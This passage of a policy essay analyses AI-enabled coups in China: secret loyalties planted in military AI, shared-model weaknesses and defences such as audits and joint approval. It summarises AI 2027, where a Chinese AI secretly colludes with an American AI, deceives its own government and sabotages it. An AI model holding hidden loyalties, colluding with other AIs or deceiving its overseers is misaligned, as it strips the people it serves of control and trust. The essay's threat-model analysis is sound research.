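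The last row is a reason not to exaggerate the danger. Human forces seldom decide independently of one another. If the first force to defect makes the second more likely to follow, the plot already has a 0.144 chance of success without a shared model, and the shared model only doubles it. The example also assumes that the model gives the orders, whereas officers can ignore a model that only advises them.

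Security forces that buy AI systems separately can still end up with the same weakness. Davidson and colleagues warn that if one developer's AI designs most military systems, those systems may reuse the same flawed software. The Chinese army has bought many small systems from many companies, which reduces this risk. But some of its robot dogs and some discipline inspectors have used DeepSeek's models. Anyone can download these models, and an organization that runs its own copy is protected from later changes at the company, but not from anything hidden in the model before the download.

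### Which defences would a ruler accept?

Buying AI from separate suppliers is probably the easiest defence for a ruler to accept, because it restores the independence of his forces without limiting his own power. China has several capable developers, but they are not fully independent of one another. WireScreen found that Tencent had invested in all five of the leading start-ups, and the same officials can put pressure on all the developers. Each new supplier also gives another group of engineers access to the ruler's security systems.

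The ruler might also keep human units in reserve, with radios and vehicles that don't depend on the AI. These units could retake a building from a few captured robots. But a reserve strong enough to do that could also turn on him, which is the guardianship dilemma again. Its officers might also wait if they couldn't tell which side was winning.

A ruler would welcome audits for loyalties to his rivals. Davidson and colleagues want independent auditors who can see the model's internals, its training data and the history of its code. An auditor who worked for Xi could look for a hidden loyalty to a general, but would have no reason to object to an open loyalty to Xi. Xi would also have to trust the auditor, who would be well placed to hide a loyalty of his own in the model. Two competing teams could check each other if they reported to different ministers.

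Joint approval is much less attractive to a ruler. Davidson and colleagues recommend that no single person control enough military AI to stage a coup, and that important orders require agreement from several officials or even a judge. Such a rule would stop a security minister from using the robots against Xi, but it would also stop Xi from using them against the minister, and it would let Xi's colleagues keep the power to refuse him, which AI might otherwise remove. A judge's veto would add little in China, where the courts answer to the party.

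Another proposal is to make AI systems follow the law. In China, this might strengthen the ruler, because a system that enforced the party's ban on factions would report Politburo members who were checking whether they had enough votes to replace him.

Davidson and colleagues hope that powerful people will accept limits on themselves because nobody yet knows who will be in a position to seize power. That argument could appeal to most of the Politburo, whose members can't know which of them might be arrested next. It is much weaker for Xi, who is already in that position. He might still accept joint approval in one area, such as changes to the software that guards his compound, if he feared his aides more than his colleagues.

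### A coup in "AI 2027"

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, includes an imagined coup in China. In one of its two endings, the leading American and Chinese AI systems negotiate a peace treaty in 2028. The Chinese system, DeepCent-2, secretly agrees to let the American system overthrow the Chinese government in return for a larger share of the resources in space, and tells the government only about the public treaty. Both countries then replace their chips with new ones that can run only an AI built to enforce the deal.

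In the AI 2027 scenario, pro-democracy protests spread across China around 2030, and the party's own AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress them. A bloodless coup follows with the help of drones, and then democratic elections. The scenario is a forecasting exercise whose stated uncertainty grows substantially after 2026. According to *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, Chinese-language reports left out the politically sensitive parts, even though people in China could open the scenario's website.

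This coup depends on the same weakness as factional capture, though it isn't an example of it because no Chinese politician plans the coup. The party has entrusted its security to AI systems that serve someone else, and it discovers this only when it needs them.

### Objections to the threat model

The blog post *AI 2027 is a scenario not a prediction* argues that an AI's skill at programming or mathematics does not show that it could run a political coup, and that physical obstacles slow the use of machines. The first objection is weaker against a faction than against an AI plotting alone, because the faction's members would supply the political skill. The second applies to both, since a faction cannot capture robot guards that the ruler has not yet bought.

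Davidson and colleagues worry about military automation largely because it would replace soldiers who would refuse to join a coup in a democracy. But soldiers and security officers mostly did what the plotters asked when Beria was arrested in 1953, Khrushchev was removed in 1964 and the Gang of Four were arrested in 1976. Machines that never refuse would therefore help plotters less in a one-party state than in a democracy. Their main benefit to plotters in a one-party state would be secrecy, since fewer people would have to know about the plot.

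Plotters might also have simpler options than building a secret loyalty into a robot's model, such as changing the list of people whose orders the robot accepts. A secret loyalty also has to be planted long in advance, and alliances at the top of the party may not last that long. Suppose an engineer had hidden a loyalty to Zhang Youxia in the army's software in 2024, when Zhang seemed to be Xi's closest ally among the generals. By early 2026 Zhang was in detention and could give no orders, and the software would have been evidence against him and the engineer.
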